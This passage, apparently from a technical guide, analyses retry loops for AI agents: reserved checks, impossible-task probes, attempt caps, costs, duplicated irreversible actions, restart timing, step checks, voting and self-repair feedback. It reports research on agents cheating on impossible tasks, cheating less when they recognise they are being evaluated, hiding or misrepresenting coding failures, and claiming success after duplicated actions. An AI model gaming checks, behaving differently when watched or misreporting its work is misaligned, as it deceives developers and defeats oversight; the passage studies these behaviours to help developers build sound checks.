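If the loop retries whenever a hidden test fails, it selects for outputs that pass the hidden tests too. Wu and colleagues advise holding some checks back until the loop has chosen an output, which avoids this problem. The loop runs the reserved checks once, on the output it is about to return, and returns nothing if any of them fails.

Suppose the reserved check accepts 95% of correct outputs and 10% of exploits. In the earlier example with ten attempts, it would reduce the share of exploits among returned outputs from 19% to 2.4%. It would also reject one correct output in twenty, and developers would have to build a check different enough from the first to catch the exploits that the first one misses.

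Retrying after the reserved check fails would recover some of the lost correct outputs, but would also let more exploits through. On an unsolvable task with h = 0.02 and fifty attempts, an exploit gets through 6% of the time if the reserved check is used once, and 10% of the time if the agent retries after each failure. Retrying would also mean the check is no longer an independent measure. When it is used only once per task, it gives the developer a running estimate of how often the main checker wrongly accepts an output.

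### Using unsolvable tasks as a probe

A developer can include a few impossible tasks in the pilot and count how many end with an accepted output. Since these tasks have no honest solution, every acceptance is a failure of the checker or the agent. Running the whole retry loop on each task is more likely to reveal such failures than making a single attempt. If each attempt has a 2% chance of a false pass (h = 0.02), one attempt at each of twenty impossible tasks has a 33% chance of producing at least one, while ten attempts at each have a 98% chance.

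Such a probe requires only making the tasks impossible and running the agent on them. Zhong and colleagues had a language model alter the tests, then checked that both the original fix and an empty patch failed them. They removed 8.8% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value because one of those patches still passed. Cheating rates differ a lot between benchmarks, so the probe should resemble the loop's real tasks.

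An agent may also behave better because it recognises the probe. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from a single test environment, but cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested affected a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for the related model Claude Mythos 5.2.

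False passes on a probe are strong evidence of a problem, but finding none is only weak evidence that the loop is safe.

### Limiting attempts and letting the agent report failure

A cap on attempts directly limits selection. With h = 0.02, the chance of a false pass on an unsolvable task is 6% with three attempts, 18% with ten, and 64% with fifty. But a cap also loses the tasks that a later attempt would have solved. In the earlier example, a cap of three instead of ten loses about 5 percentage points of right outputs and avoids 6 points of exploits. The case for a cap rests mainly on this arithmetic, since neither *ImpossibleBench* nor *SpecBench* varied the number of fresh attempts.

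Letting agents report failure gives them an alternative to cheating. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a run by sending a message asking for human help. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Success on the ordinary tasks fell slightly, and a person has to read the agents' messages.

The loop has to treat such a report as a reason to stop. If it retries as it would after any other failed attempt, it will keep going until an agent cheats. If each run had a 9% chance of cheating, five runs at an impossible task would have a 38% chance of producing a false pass. A developer who worries that agents give up too easily could allow one fresh attempt after a report, then send the task to a person.

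This option works only if agents report honestly, and their honesty can change between versions of a model. In coding tasks that OpenAI chose to provoke dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) relays a report that the later GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures in OpenAI's tests, but does not give the baseline.

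## What retries cost, and when to check each step instead

The earlier examples charged $2 for each attempt and nothing for checking the output or cleaning up afterwards. Let G be the cost of generating an output, V the cost of checking it and R the cost of restoring a clean starting state. The checker accepts an attempt with probability a = pt + (1 − p)f, so the loop makes 1/a attempts on average, and

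cost of one accepted output = (G + V + R) / a

If every task has the same p, a limit on attempts lowers the total bill and the number of accepted outputs in the same proportion, so this ratio doesn't change.

Some accepted outputs are wrong, so each right output costs more than each accepted one, at (G + V + R) / (pt). Having a person review each accepted output at a cost of H adds H divided by precision to the cost of each right output. Suppose generation costs $2, a check 30 cents and a reset 10 cents, with p = 0.3, t = 0.95 and f = 0.05. An accepted output then costs $7.50 and a right one $8.42. If an engineer paid $60 an hour spends 15 minutes reviewing each accepted output, the review adds $16.84 per right output, twice the cost of running the loop.

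With a perfect checker, the formula reduces to the cost of an attempt divided by p, which *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) uses to compare models. This measure is infinite for a task the model cannot solve. A real loop stops at its limit, but the developer still pays for every failed attempt up to that point. A developer should therefore divide the pilot's total cost by the number of correct outputs. At $2.40 per attempt and a limit of nine, the earlier imaginary agent that could never solve half its tasks would cost about $26 per solved task, compared with $8 for the one whose tasks were all equally hard.

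### What agent runs cost in 2026

In June 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) put the average cost of a task in its Intelligence Index at $1.78 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $3.25 for Claude Fable 5. In September, it found that GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on coding-agent tasks at about 60% of the cost.

Smaller models can be far cheaper. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna cost about 80% less per task than GPT-5.6 Sol and scored 51 on the index to Sol's 59. With a perfect checker, retrying Luna on a given task is cheaper than retrying Sol if Luna's p is more than a fifth of Sol's. With an imperfect checker, Luna's lower p can also reduce precision.

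The cost of an agent run can differ widely from the average. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight somewhat older models, running each four times on every SWE-bench Verified task. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical chat about code, mostly because each model call includes the history of the run so far. The most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and 30 times as much in extreme cases. The expensive runs were not reliably more accurate, and the agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files during them.

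Failed runs also tend to cost more than successful ones. All eight models failed the same 100 tasks and solved the same 230, and they generally used more tokens on the ones they failed. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. Estimating a loop's cost from successful runs alone therefore gives too low a figure. If a successful run costs $1.50, a failed run costs $2.20 and p is 0.3, there are on average 2.33 failures per success, so getting one success costs $6.63. Pricing every run at $1.50 would give only $5.

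Models forecast these costs poorly. In tests by Bai and colleagues, the models' forecasts were too low and had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that predicting a new task's cost from four other tasks gave a median error of 161%, and recommends making one cheap run of the new task first.

Running the environment can cost as much as the model calls. In *AlphaLab* (2026), where agents design and run machine-learning experiments, a typical campaign of 50 experiments cost $120 to $200 in model calls. The 12 to 48 hours of GPU time would have added $100 to $600 at cloud prices.

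### One after another or all at once

Running attempts one at a time costs less because the loop stops at the first acceptance, but running them in parallel is faster. The table continues the $2.40 example with a limit of nine attempts, each taking 20 minutes.

| Attempts running at once | Average number of attempts | Average cost per task | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | $7.27 | 61 minutes |
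| 3 | 4.2 | $10.18 | 28 minutes |
| 9 | 9 | $21.60 | 20 minutes |

All three arrangements end with an accepted output on 97% of tasks. Running three attempts at a time costs 40% more but cuts the wait by more than half, which is often worthwhile if someone is waiting for the result. Each parallel attempt also needs its own copy of the environment.

Coverage also grows slowly as batches get larger. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, found that taking the best of many independent agents soon stopped helping, even when a checker scored every attempt. They gave a 27-billion-parameter model a budget of 100 agents on 12 long tasks, such as writing formal proofs and fast GPU code. Ten teams of ten collaborating agents beat 100 separate agents on ten of the tasks. Collaboration raised the average result, and keeping the teams separate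 preserved some of the benefit of variation. On general agent tasks, *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that weak verification limited the benefit of parallel attempts, because a correct output did not always become the final answer.

### Actions that cannot be undone

A developer who uses plain retrying assumes that failed attempts have no lasting effects. If an agent e-mails a customer and the checker then rejects its work, the next attempt may send another e-mail. If every attempt sends one, and each has a success probability of p = 0.3, a customer would get more than three e-mails on average with a perfect checker and no limit on attempts. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which a developer can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, which a developer can restore only in part.

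Restoring a saved state can even cause the duplicate. In an example from *ACRFence* (2026), an agent transfers money and the framework then restores a checkpoint from before the transfer. The model repeats the call with a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a new transaction. *ACRFence* lists reports of such problems, including e-mails sent twice, in 12 agent frameworks.

The same thing can happen within one attempt when a request times out. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models in a sandbox with six simulated services, including billing, e-mail and software deployment. When the service had carried out the request and only its reply was lost, the six strongest models looked for the result before trying again, and duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes. When the request was still on its way, they looked, found nothing, sent it again and caused a duplicate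 in 56% of episodes. Across the experiments, agents reported success in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, so the checker has to count the charges or messages in the service's own records.

The standard remedy is an *idempotency key*, a label on a request that makes the service carry it out at most once. When every service accepted these keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first request or changed it when they retried, so the loop, rather than the agent, should assign the key. Waiting before checking again worked when delays were short and predictable. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, 84% of episodes succeeded without a duplicate with waits of up to an hour, compared with 94% with automatically attached keys and almost no waiting.

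A key prevents a second charge but does not correct the first. If the first attempt charges $500 instead of $50, a service like the one in Li's sandbox will reject a second request that reuses the key with a different amount, so the agent has to refund the difference as a new action.

Retrying becomes safe if the loop keeps the agent's actions from affecting the real world until the checker accepts them. In a *sandbox*, the agent works on a copy of the database or repository, which the loop deletes after a failed attempt. The loop can *stage* actions that have an outside recipient. *Cordon* (2026) holds e-mails, payments and other external effects until the whole transaction passes validation, then releases them with idempotency keys. If validation fails, it discards them and restores the local files.

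Staging doesn't work if the agent needs a response before it can continue, such as a customer's answer or a confirmed booking number. A developer can split the task at that point, so that the agent sends the message once and retries the parts before and after it separately. After an action has gone out, the system can only compensate for it. *POLAR* (2026) traces this approach to the *saga* pattern of 1987, in which each action in a long transaction has a compensating action that the system runs if a later step fails. A refund still leaves the customer with two charges on a statement, which Li counts as a duplicate. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

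### When to abandon a long attempt

Some attempts run far longer than others, so stopping one early and starting again can save time. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman analysed this choice in 1993 for algorithms that always give the right answer but take a random amount of time. If half the runs take 5 minutes and half take 100, letting each run finish takes 52.5 minutes on average, while restarting every 5 minutes until one finishes takes an average of 10.

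"Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms" proves that when the distribution of running times is known, no strategy has a lower average time than restarting at one well-chosen cutoff. The average total time is the mean time spent on each run, including the runs cut short, divided by the chance that a run finishes before the cutoff. When the distribution is unknown, the paper proposes running for 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 units of time and so on. This sequence takes longer than the best cutoff by at most a logarithmic factor.

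An agent can finish quickly with a wrong output, so choosing a cutoff time depends on the chance of getting an accepted output by then. Suppose ten attempts at one task give accepted outputs after 10, 12, 14 and 40 minutes and rejected ones after 20 and 30. The other four reach the 60-minute limit without an output. The ten attempts take 366 minutes in total, or about 92 per accepted output. A cutoff at 14 minutes would give three accepted outputs in 134 minutes, or about 45 each. The attempts should all come from the same task. If tasks are mixed, most of the quick successes come from easy tasks, and an early cutoff looks efficient mainly because it excludes the hard ones.

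To decide whether to continue a run or start over, a developer can compare the chance of success per dollar still to be spent. A fresh attempt that costs $2 and succeeds 30% of the time offers 15 percentage points per dollar, so a run that needs another $1 to finish is worth continuing unless its chance of success has fallen below 15%. If the developer can't tell good runs from bad ones, continuing is always better, because finishing a run costs less than starting a new one.

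Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, found that early signs do not distinguish runs that will succeed from runs that will fail. They analysed 147,002 recorded runs of coding agents in four combinations of model and scaffold. They tried to predict success 20,000 tokens into a run, using counts of the agent's actions and a small trained language model. Given one successful and one failed run at the same task, these methods ranked the successful run higher about half the time, no better than chance. With a limit of 75,000 tokens shared between the original run and its replacement, restarting the lowest-scoring runs solved fewer tasks than letting all of them continue. With Qwen3-Coder, for example, the share solved fell from 46.2% to 41.5%. Continuing solved more tasks with fewer tokens in 216 of the 224 configurations they tried.

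Stopping can still save money if the developer accepts some lost successes. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to detect failing runs in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*. When set to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, it reduced total token use by 14.6% to 20.4%. To test restarts, they raised that share to about 25% and gave each replacement run a fresh budget. Restarting from scratch raised the share of issues solved only from 66.6% to 66.8%, while making the old run's code edits available to the new run raised it to 71.8%. The tiny gain from restarting from scratch fits the finding by Srinivasan and colleagues that the chance of success depends much more on the task than on how the run begins.

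Some runs have a good point at which to restart. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) looked for points in recorded runs where a fresh start had a better estimated chance of success than continuing. When the researchers restarted 30 such runs eight times each, 39% of the fresh attempts succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. But always restarting at step 10 lowered the success rate by 7 percentage points, and restarting where a model judge located the error did not help either. A generous limit on time or tokens is safer until a developer has a signal for when to restart that works on repeated attempts at the same task.

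### Why long tasks need checks along the way

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and failures can be detected only at the end. Then 0.95^20, or 36%, of runs succeed, so retrying the whole task until it succeeds takes 2.8 runs on average, or 56 steps. If a perfect checker ran after each step and the agent repeated only the steps it got wrong, each step would take 1/0.95 tries on average and the whole task would take about 21. For a 100-step task, whole-task retries take about 16,900 steps on average, compared with 105 when each step is checked.

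In general, for n steps that are each right with probability s, the averages are:

whole-task retries: n / s^n

a perfect check at each step: n / s

The calculation makes several assumptions:

- Steps succeed or fail independently, and a single wrong step spoils the result.
- A failed run continues to its last step.
- A repeated step again has a 95% chance, so there is no step that the agent always gets wrong.
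- The loop can undo a wrong step before repeating it.
- Checks cost nothing.

Real agents notice and fix some of their own mistakes, so they need fewer whole-task retries. If an agent corrected a third of its wrong steps at no extra cost, the 20-step task would take 39 steps on average and the 100-step task about 3,000. Checking each step would still be much cheaper for the long task. If the agent always gets a particular step wrong, the task will fail even with step checks, but they reveal the problem before the agent spends money on the remaining steps.

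The cost of checking matters more for short tasks. For the 20-step task, checking every step saves money if a check costs less than 1.65 times as much as a step. For a five-step task, a check has to cost less than about a quarter as much as a step. A developer can also check less often and, when a check fails, repeat every step since the previous check. The table shows the average total cost of the 100-step task as a multiple of the cost of one step.

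| Steps between checks | Free checks | Each check costs 1 step | Each check costs 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 211 | 632 |
| 5 | 129 | 155 | 258 |
| 10 | 167 | 184 | 251 |
| 20 | 279 | 293 | 349 |
| 100 | 16,890 | 17,059 | 17,735 |

Even a few checks avoid most of the wasted work, so a developer can put them where results are easiest to verify, such as after the program compiles or the data loads.

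Step checks also make mistakes, and these accumulate over a run. If the check accepts every correct step and one in ten wrong steps, 99.5% of accepted steps are correct. About 10% of 20-step runs and 41% of 100-step runs then end with a hidden error. A final check is still necessary, but it rejects far fewer runs than it would without step checks. With a perfect final check, the 100-step task takes 177 steps on average, including restarts.

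### Choosing each action before taking it

A robot that knocks over a tower cannot simply undo the step. *RoboVerify* (Liu, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) checks each action before the robot carries it out. A fast learned policy controls the robot until it fails, and then a language-model agent takes over. In each round, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash proposes five actions independently of one another, using software tools to measure the scene. Code compiles the measurements, such as the distance between the gripper's target and the nearest objects, into a table. The same model then chooses an action in a fresh context that excludes the reasoning behind the proposals.

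This raised the recovery rate from 19.8% to 46.0% across 520 episodes in three simulators. Each episode began from a real failure of the policy. GPT-6 Astra, proposing one action per round, reached 51.4%. On a real robot, with 24 trials per method, the success rate on three complete tasks rose from 20.8% to 75.0%, compared with 79.2% for Astra.

The gain came from the choice of action. In an ablation on 120 episodes, choosing one of the five proposals at random gave 20.0% success, close to the 17.5% with a single proposal. Choosing without the table of measurements gave 32.5%, and the full system gave 44.2%. Liu and colleagues estimate that the share of sound rounds rose from 94.3% to 98.3%, which over 20 rounds would raise the chance of success from 31% to 71%. They fitted these rates to episodes that Astra had recovered, so the rates leave out many of the hardest failures.

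The costs on one of the simulators, RoboDojo, show why the reset belongs in the formula.

| Agent | Recovered | Cost per episode | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one proposal | 25.0% | $0.19 | $0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with RoboVerify | 50.5% | $1.09 | $2.16 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one proposal | 55.0% | $11.18 | $20.32 |

On model costs alone, a single proposal has the lowest cost per success, and retrying whole episodes would seem better than checking each action. But in the real-robot trials, a person had to reset the scene for each attempt. If every attempt had the same chance of success, RoboVerify would cost less per success than a single proposal once a reset cost more than about 70 cents. At $1 per reset, a success would cost $4.14 with RoboVerify and $4.76 with a single proposal.

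### Voting on a million steps

When no program can check a step, several independent answers can serve as the check. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves.

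Each call to the small model gpt-4.1-mini covered a single move. The model received the overall strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting positions. The system repeated the call for each move until one answer had three more votes than any other. It discarded badly formatted answers and those longer than 750 tokens, because the model made more mistakes in long answers. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

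If each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes agree, the answer that first gets k votes ahead is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If one vote in 1,000 is wrong, requiring a lead of two votes would leave a 65% chance of at least one error in the million moves, while requiring a lead of three would cut that chance to about 0.1%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. In the 100-step example, where each step is right 95% of the time, requiring a lead of three would take about 333 calls and leave a hidden error in 1.4% of runs.

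Voting on longer pieces of work takes much more compute, because two answers match only if every move in them matches. With m moves per call, the compute grows in proportion to 1/p^(m − 1), the same factor by which whole-task retries exceed step checks.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the strategy, so they tested whether it could carry out a plan, not find one. Each position also had one correct next move, which made votes easy to compare. Two coding agents can write different correct patches, so a voting loop would need another model or a set of tests to decide whether the patches agree.

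Voting also depends on errors being mostly random, because a systematic error would win the vote. When Meyerson and colleagues asked for two answers for each of 10,000 moves, no move had two wrong answers. In the full run, though, some moves were much harder than others, and one needed 18 rounds of votes.

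## Showing the agent its failed attempt

The most common repair, which researchers call *self-repair*, is to return the failed output to the model with the error and ask for a correction. Suppose a model has to write a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list, and it writes `sorted(xs)[-2]`. For the list 5, 5, 3, the function returns 5, but the right answer is 3. The retry prompt contains the task, the failed program, the list, the returned answer and the correct one.

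The error may show the model exactly what to fix, while a fresh attempt could repeat the same mistake. But the prompt also contains a wrong program, and the model may stay too close to it.

Two methods from 2023, Reflexion and Self-Refine, had models criticise their own output in words before trying again, and both did better than a single attempt. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, also accounted for the compute used by repairs. They found that self-repair was often no better than using the same compute for more independent attempts, and that its success depended on the quality of the feedback.

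### Taking the retry prompt apart

Verma tested which parts of the retry prompt help. The 1.5-billion-parameter model described earlier was the smallest of three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder in the main experiment. Each model wrote one program for each of the 378 tasks, then had up to eight retries on the tasks it had failed. The retries came in four versions:

- *Fresh attempt:* the prompt contains only the original task.
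- *Notice:* the prompt adds the failed program and a statement that it is incorrect.
- *Test output:* the prompt adds the failed program, the input on which it failed, the expected value and the actual value.
- *Diagnosis:* the prompt adds all of that and an instruction to explain the failure in words before rewriting the program.

The table gives the share of tasks solved and, for the retries, the output tokens used.

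| Model size | Single try | Fresh attempt | Notice | Test output | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6% | 74.9% (63,000) | 68.8% (90,000) | 68.8% (129,000) | 68.8% (345,000) |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% (76,000) | 70.9% (89,000) | 73.5% (84,000) | 74.3% (284,000) |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% (49,000) | 80.2% (59,000) | 81.0% (55,000) | 82.8% (122,000) |

Fresh attempts solved the most tasks with the two smaller models and used the fewest tokens with all three. They used fewer tokens partly because they succeeded sooner and so needed fewer retries. With the largest model, diagnosis scored 0.8 points higher than fresh attempts, which is not a statistically significant difference, and used 2.5 times as many tokens.

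As with the smallest model, the loss came from seeing the failed program. Showing the program with only a notice that it had failed lowered the score by 6.9 points at 3 billion parameters and 1.9 at 7 billion. Adding the test output recovered 2.6 and 0.8 points, but neither gain was statistically significant. Unfair scoring does not explain the result, because the same tests supplied the feedback and scored the programs, which should have favoured the versions with feedback.

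In all four versions, about half of the total gain came from the first two retries, and the seventh and eighth added almost nothing.

### Anchoring

A model that sees its earlier attempt tends to reproduce it, which Verma calls *anchoring*. When the prompt contained the failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. Models can also copy old text when they rewrite only a marked section of a program.

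A copy of a wrong program is usually wrong too, so copying wastes retries. Suppose a fresh attempt succeeds with probability q, a share s of the repairs merely copy the failed program, and a repair that does change the program succeeds with probability r. A repair then beats a fresh attempt only if

(1 − s) × r > q

If half of the repairs are copies of the failed attempt, the other half must succeed twice as often as fresh attempts for the two methods to solve equally many tasks. If the other half succeed at the same rate as fresh attempts, and that rate, q, is 10%, eight repairs solve 34% of tasks while eight fresh attempts solve 57%.

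Better models lose less from anchoring. Verma repeated the experiment with two models from the DeepSeek-Coder family and with an uncompressed copy of the smallest Qwen model. The weakest of the six, a DeepSeek model that solved 20.1% of tasks in a single try, lost 13.8 points from seeing its failed programs. The strongest, which solved 70.9%, lost 1.9. The correlation between single-try success and the size of the penalty was 0.96 across the six, and 0.92 without the weakest model. Six unevenly spaced points cannot establish a general rule, but the pattern makes sense. The larger Qwen models kept about as close to their earlier programs as the smaller ones did, but a better model's failed program is more often nearly right, so a small edit is more likely to fix it.

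A long prompt might also distract a small model, whatever the prompt contains. Verma tested this by adding two solved programs from other tasks to the original prompt, which did not measurably change single-try success. Diagnosis made the model less anchored to the failed program and cut near-identical retries by about a third. This may be why it was the best of the three versions that showed the failed program.

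### When the content of the feedback helps

İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, reached a different conclusion about feedback content. The study used three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and kept only the 290 combinations of task and model in which all eight earlier attempts had failed the visible tests. For each version of the prompt, the model wrote four new programs per combination, and the combination counted as solved if at least one program passed both the visible tests and a set of hidden ones.

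| What the prompt added to the task | Solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh attempt) | 26 |
| The failed program | 8 |
| The failed program and generic bullet points | 11 |
| The failed program and facts from running it | 26 |

The generic bullet points were a placebo. They had the same layout and number of points as the facts but contained no information about the failure. Agents solved 15 more combinations with the facts than with the placebo, a statistically significant difference, whereas Verma found no measurable benefit from test output.

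The choice of tasks can explain much of this disagreement. İşcan's facts helped on 5.2% of very hard combinations. In Verma's experiment, the smallest model failed to solve about a quarter of the tasks in eight fresh attempts. If test output helped on 5.2% of those tasks and made no difference elsewhere, the overall gain would be about 1.3 points, which is within Verma's observed range of 0 to 2.6 and too small for that experiment to detect. Information about a specific error should also matter more on such tasks, because a failure that persists through eight attempts is more likely to be systematic.

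In both studies, showing a small model only its failed program was worse than a fresh attempt, and adding details of the failure did no better than a fresh attempt. In İşcan's study, the details only made up for the harm done by showing the code. Even that benefit is uncertain, because the placebo did better than the details in a small separate sample.

Feedback may also need to be about the specific program being repaired. İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, replaced the facts about one program with error patterns learned from earlier failures. On 40 hard cases, the model solved 10 when prompted with the learned patterns and 12 with a placebo of the same form. Training a small add-on on the model's errors did not help either. With it, the model solved 8 cases, as many as the untrained model, and with an add-on trained on mismatched errors it solved 10. These counts are too small to rule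 out a modest benefit, and they come from visible tests only.

The form of a feedback prompt can affect results far more than its content. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) had two models write software tests over three rounds of feedback. Compared with placebo feedback, detailed feedback from running the tests raised Qwen2.5's result by 0.13 percentage points and lowered Qwen3.5's by 0.50. Compared with a plain prompt, the placebo lowered Qwen2.5's result by 11.4 points and raised Qwen3.5's by 4.5. Without the placebo, a developer could have concluded that the feedback's content hurt Qwen2.5 and helped Qwen3.5.

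### Self-criticism at equal token cost

Some loops have no outside checker, so the model has to look for its own mistakes. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, tested seven prompting methods on mathematics problems without telling the model whether its answers were right. Each method was compared with asking the same question several times and returning the most common answer, using the same number of output tokens. The models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and each answered 150 questions from each of two benchmarks.

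Repeated sampling did significantly better than the other method in ten of the 36 comparisons and significantly worse in none. Two of those ten differences remain significant under a stricter correction for multiple comparisons. Still, methods that make the model criticise, rewrite or choose among its own answers did worse than repeated sampling in all 18 comparisons involving them.

In five of the six combinations of model and benchmark, Self-Refine's three rounds of criticism and rewriting ended with exactly the same accuracy as a single answer but used roughly five to six times as many tokens. The model must have either left its answers unchanged or made as many answers wrong as it corrected.

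Unlike the anchoring penalty, this loss persisted in the largest model, which had 7 billion parameters. With that model, Self-Refine scored 3.6 and 6.3 points below repeated sampling on the two benchmarks, and a version of Reflexion that always retried scored 5.5 and 10.1 points below. This is probably because the models also revised their right answers. The largest model solved 90% of the easier problems in a single attempt, so revision could break many more answers than it could fix. In Verma's experiment, by contrast, the model retried only programs that had failed the tests.

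In its standard form, Reflexion retries only if the model judges its answer wrong. The smallest model judged all its answers correct, so it never retried.

### One message from outside

These experiments used small models on short problems. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten current agents on much longer work. They turned the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each. An agent receives each request in a new conversation and continues from the code it left after the previous one. Hidden tests check the code after every request, but the agent never learns the result. A chain is complete if the final code passes all the hidden tests.

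The agents completed 95% of requests given one at a time, but only 51% of chains. They rarely found their earlier mistakes. Of the tests that failed at some point in a chain, only 27% passed again later.

Cuadron and Gupta then added a statement that external verification had failed. If hidden tests still failed after a request, the agent received the same request again in a new conversation, along with this statement, and had one round to repair the code. This raised the average completion rate to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 percentage point for GPT-5.6 Sol to 22 for GLM-5.3 and was statistically significant for seven of the ten agents.

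Repairs also added 3 to 9 percentage points to the share of chains in which a test that had passed later failed. Cuadron and Gupta attribute this to the new conversation, in which the agent has to work out again what the code does before it can fix it.

A second agent could not have supplied the message reliably. Ten models each reviewed 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong, and on average judged 53% correctly. Seven of the models were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the right ones. Claude Opus 5.5 was best at telling right implementations from wrong ones, but it accepted 77% of the wrong ones along with 92% of the right ones. When half of the implementations are right, keeping only those it accepts raises the share that are right from 50% to 54%. An agent had already submitted all the wrong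 implementations in this test as finished, so they were harder to spot than ordinary mistakes.

### Repeating the message or naming the failing test

The message doesn't tell the agent where the mistake is. Cuadron and Gupta compared two extensions of this approach, starting from the same failures by GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3. In both, the agent stayed in the conversation where it had made the mistake. It either received the bare message again after each failed repair or received one message that also named the failing tests.

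| Feedback | Failures repaired, GPT-5.6 | Failures repaired, Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bare message, 1 round | 30.0% | 31.1% |
| Bare message, 2 rounds | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Bare message, 3 rounds | 44.3% | 48.2% |
| Bare message, 4 rounds | 47.6% | 52.6% |
| Bare message, 8 rounds | 53.9% | 58.7% |
| Failing tests named, 1 round | 46.4% | 46.8% |

Naming the tests once helped about as much as sending three messages that didn't name them. Further rounds helped little, and after seven failed rounds, the eighth succeeded only 2% to 3% of the time. The failures that the agent never repaired also took more model calls, with a median of more than 70, compared with under 20 for those it did repair.

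Naming the failing tests helped even more when each repair began in a new conversation. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of failures in one round with the tests named, compared with 16.8% in one round and 28.8% in four rounds without names. GPT-6.1 Sol repaired 37.1% in one round with names, compared with 12.6% in one round and 14.4% in four without them. Repairs with named tests also broke other tests more often, in about 12% of cases for both agents, compared with 7% for Opus and 5% for Sol after a single message without names.

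A bare failure message can be too vague. For example, a request in the project cleo asked for three decorators, which are Python markers that change what a function does, and each had to register a command. The next request asked that developers be able to combine them. GPT-5.6 saw in the project's history that the decorators were new and concluded that "there was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It redesigned them so that combinations worked, but two of them no longer registered a command when used alone. The new request's hidden test passed, but two tests from the previous request failed. A message that the latest request is not satisfied would send the agent looking in the wrong place. In 38.5% of first failures, the agent likewise passed the new request's tests and broke only earlier behaviour.

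### When the checker rejects correct work

When the checker rejects a correct output, a loop that discards rejected outputs has to run another attempt. If the loop instead has the agent repair the output, the agent may also damage it. The *damage rate*, d, is the chance that a repair round makes a correct output wrong.

Cuadron and Gupta tested the effect of false failure reports by telling GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra at random that correct work had failed. The agents hardly ever left their code unchanged. In about 97% of these needless rounds, they changed the code and it still passed. GPT-5.6 broke the code in 1.4% of rounds, and GPT-6 Astra in 1.7%.

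Even this low damage rate adds up over 20 requests, and the agents also spend effort on the unnecessary rounds. The table shows the share of 100 chains completed without a failed request.

| Feedback | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 49% |
| After every failure, no false alarms | 60% | 64% |
| The same, with false alarms on 10% of correct requests | 58% | 64% |
| The same, with false alarms on 50% of correct requests | 47% | 53% |

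When agents made the needless repair in a new conversation instead, they broke a passing test more often, in 3.5% to 11.4% of rounds at the lower false-alarm rate. If the checker sometimes rejects good work, repairs are therefore safer in the conversation where the agent wrote the code.

### Whether the small-model result carries over

The small-model finding that failure details add little does not seem to hold for the agents that Cuadron and Gupta tested. For Verma's small models, details added at most 2.6 points over a bare notice of failure. For the agents, naming the failing tests raised the share of failures repaired in one round by 16 to 28 points over a bare notice. The agents got an extra try in both cases, so this gain comes from the information.

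Stronger models may make better use of information. But the names of the hidden tests can also reveal requirements that the written request left out and that the agent had no other way to learn, because it never sees the tests themselves. A language model re-examined some of the failures and attributed about a sixth of the total to a test that was stricter than the request or conflicted with it.

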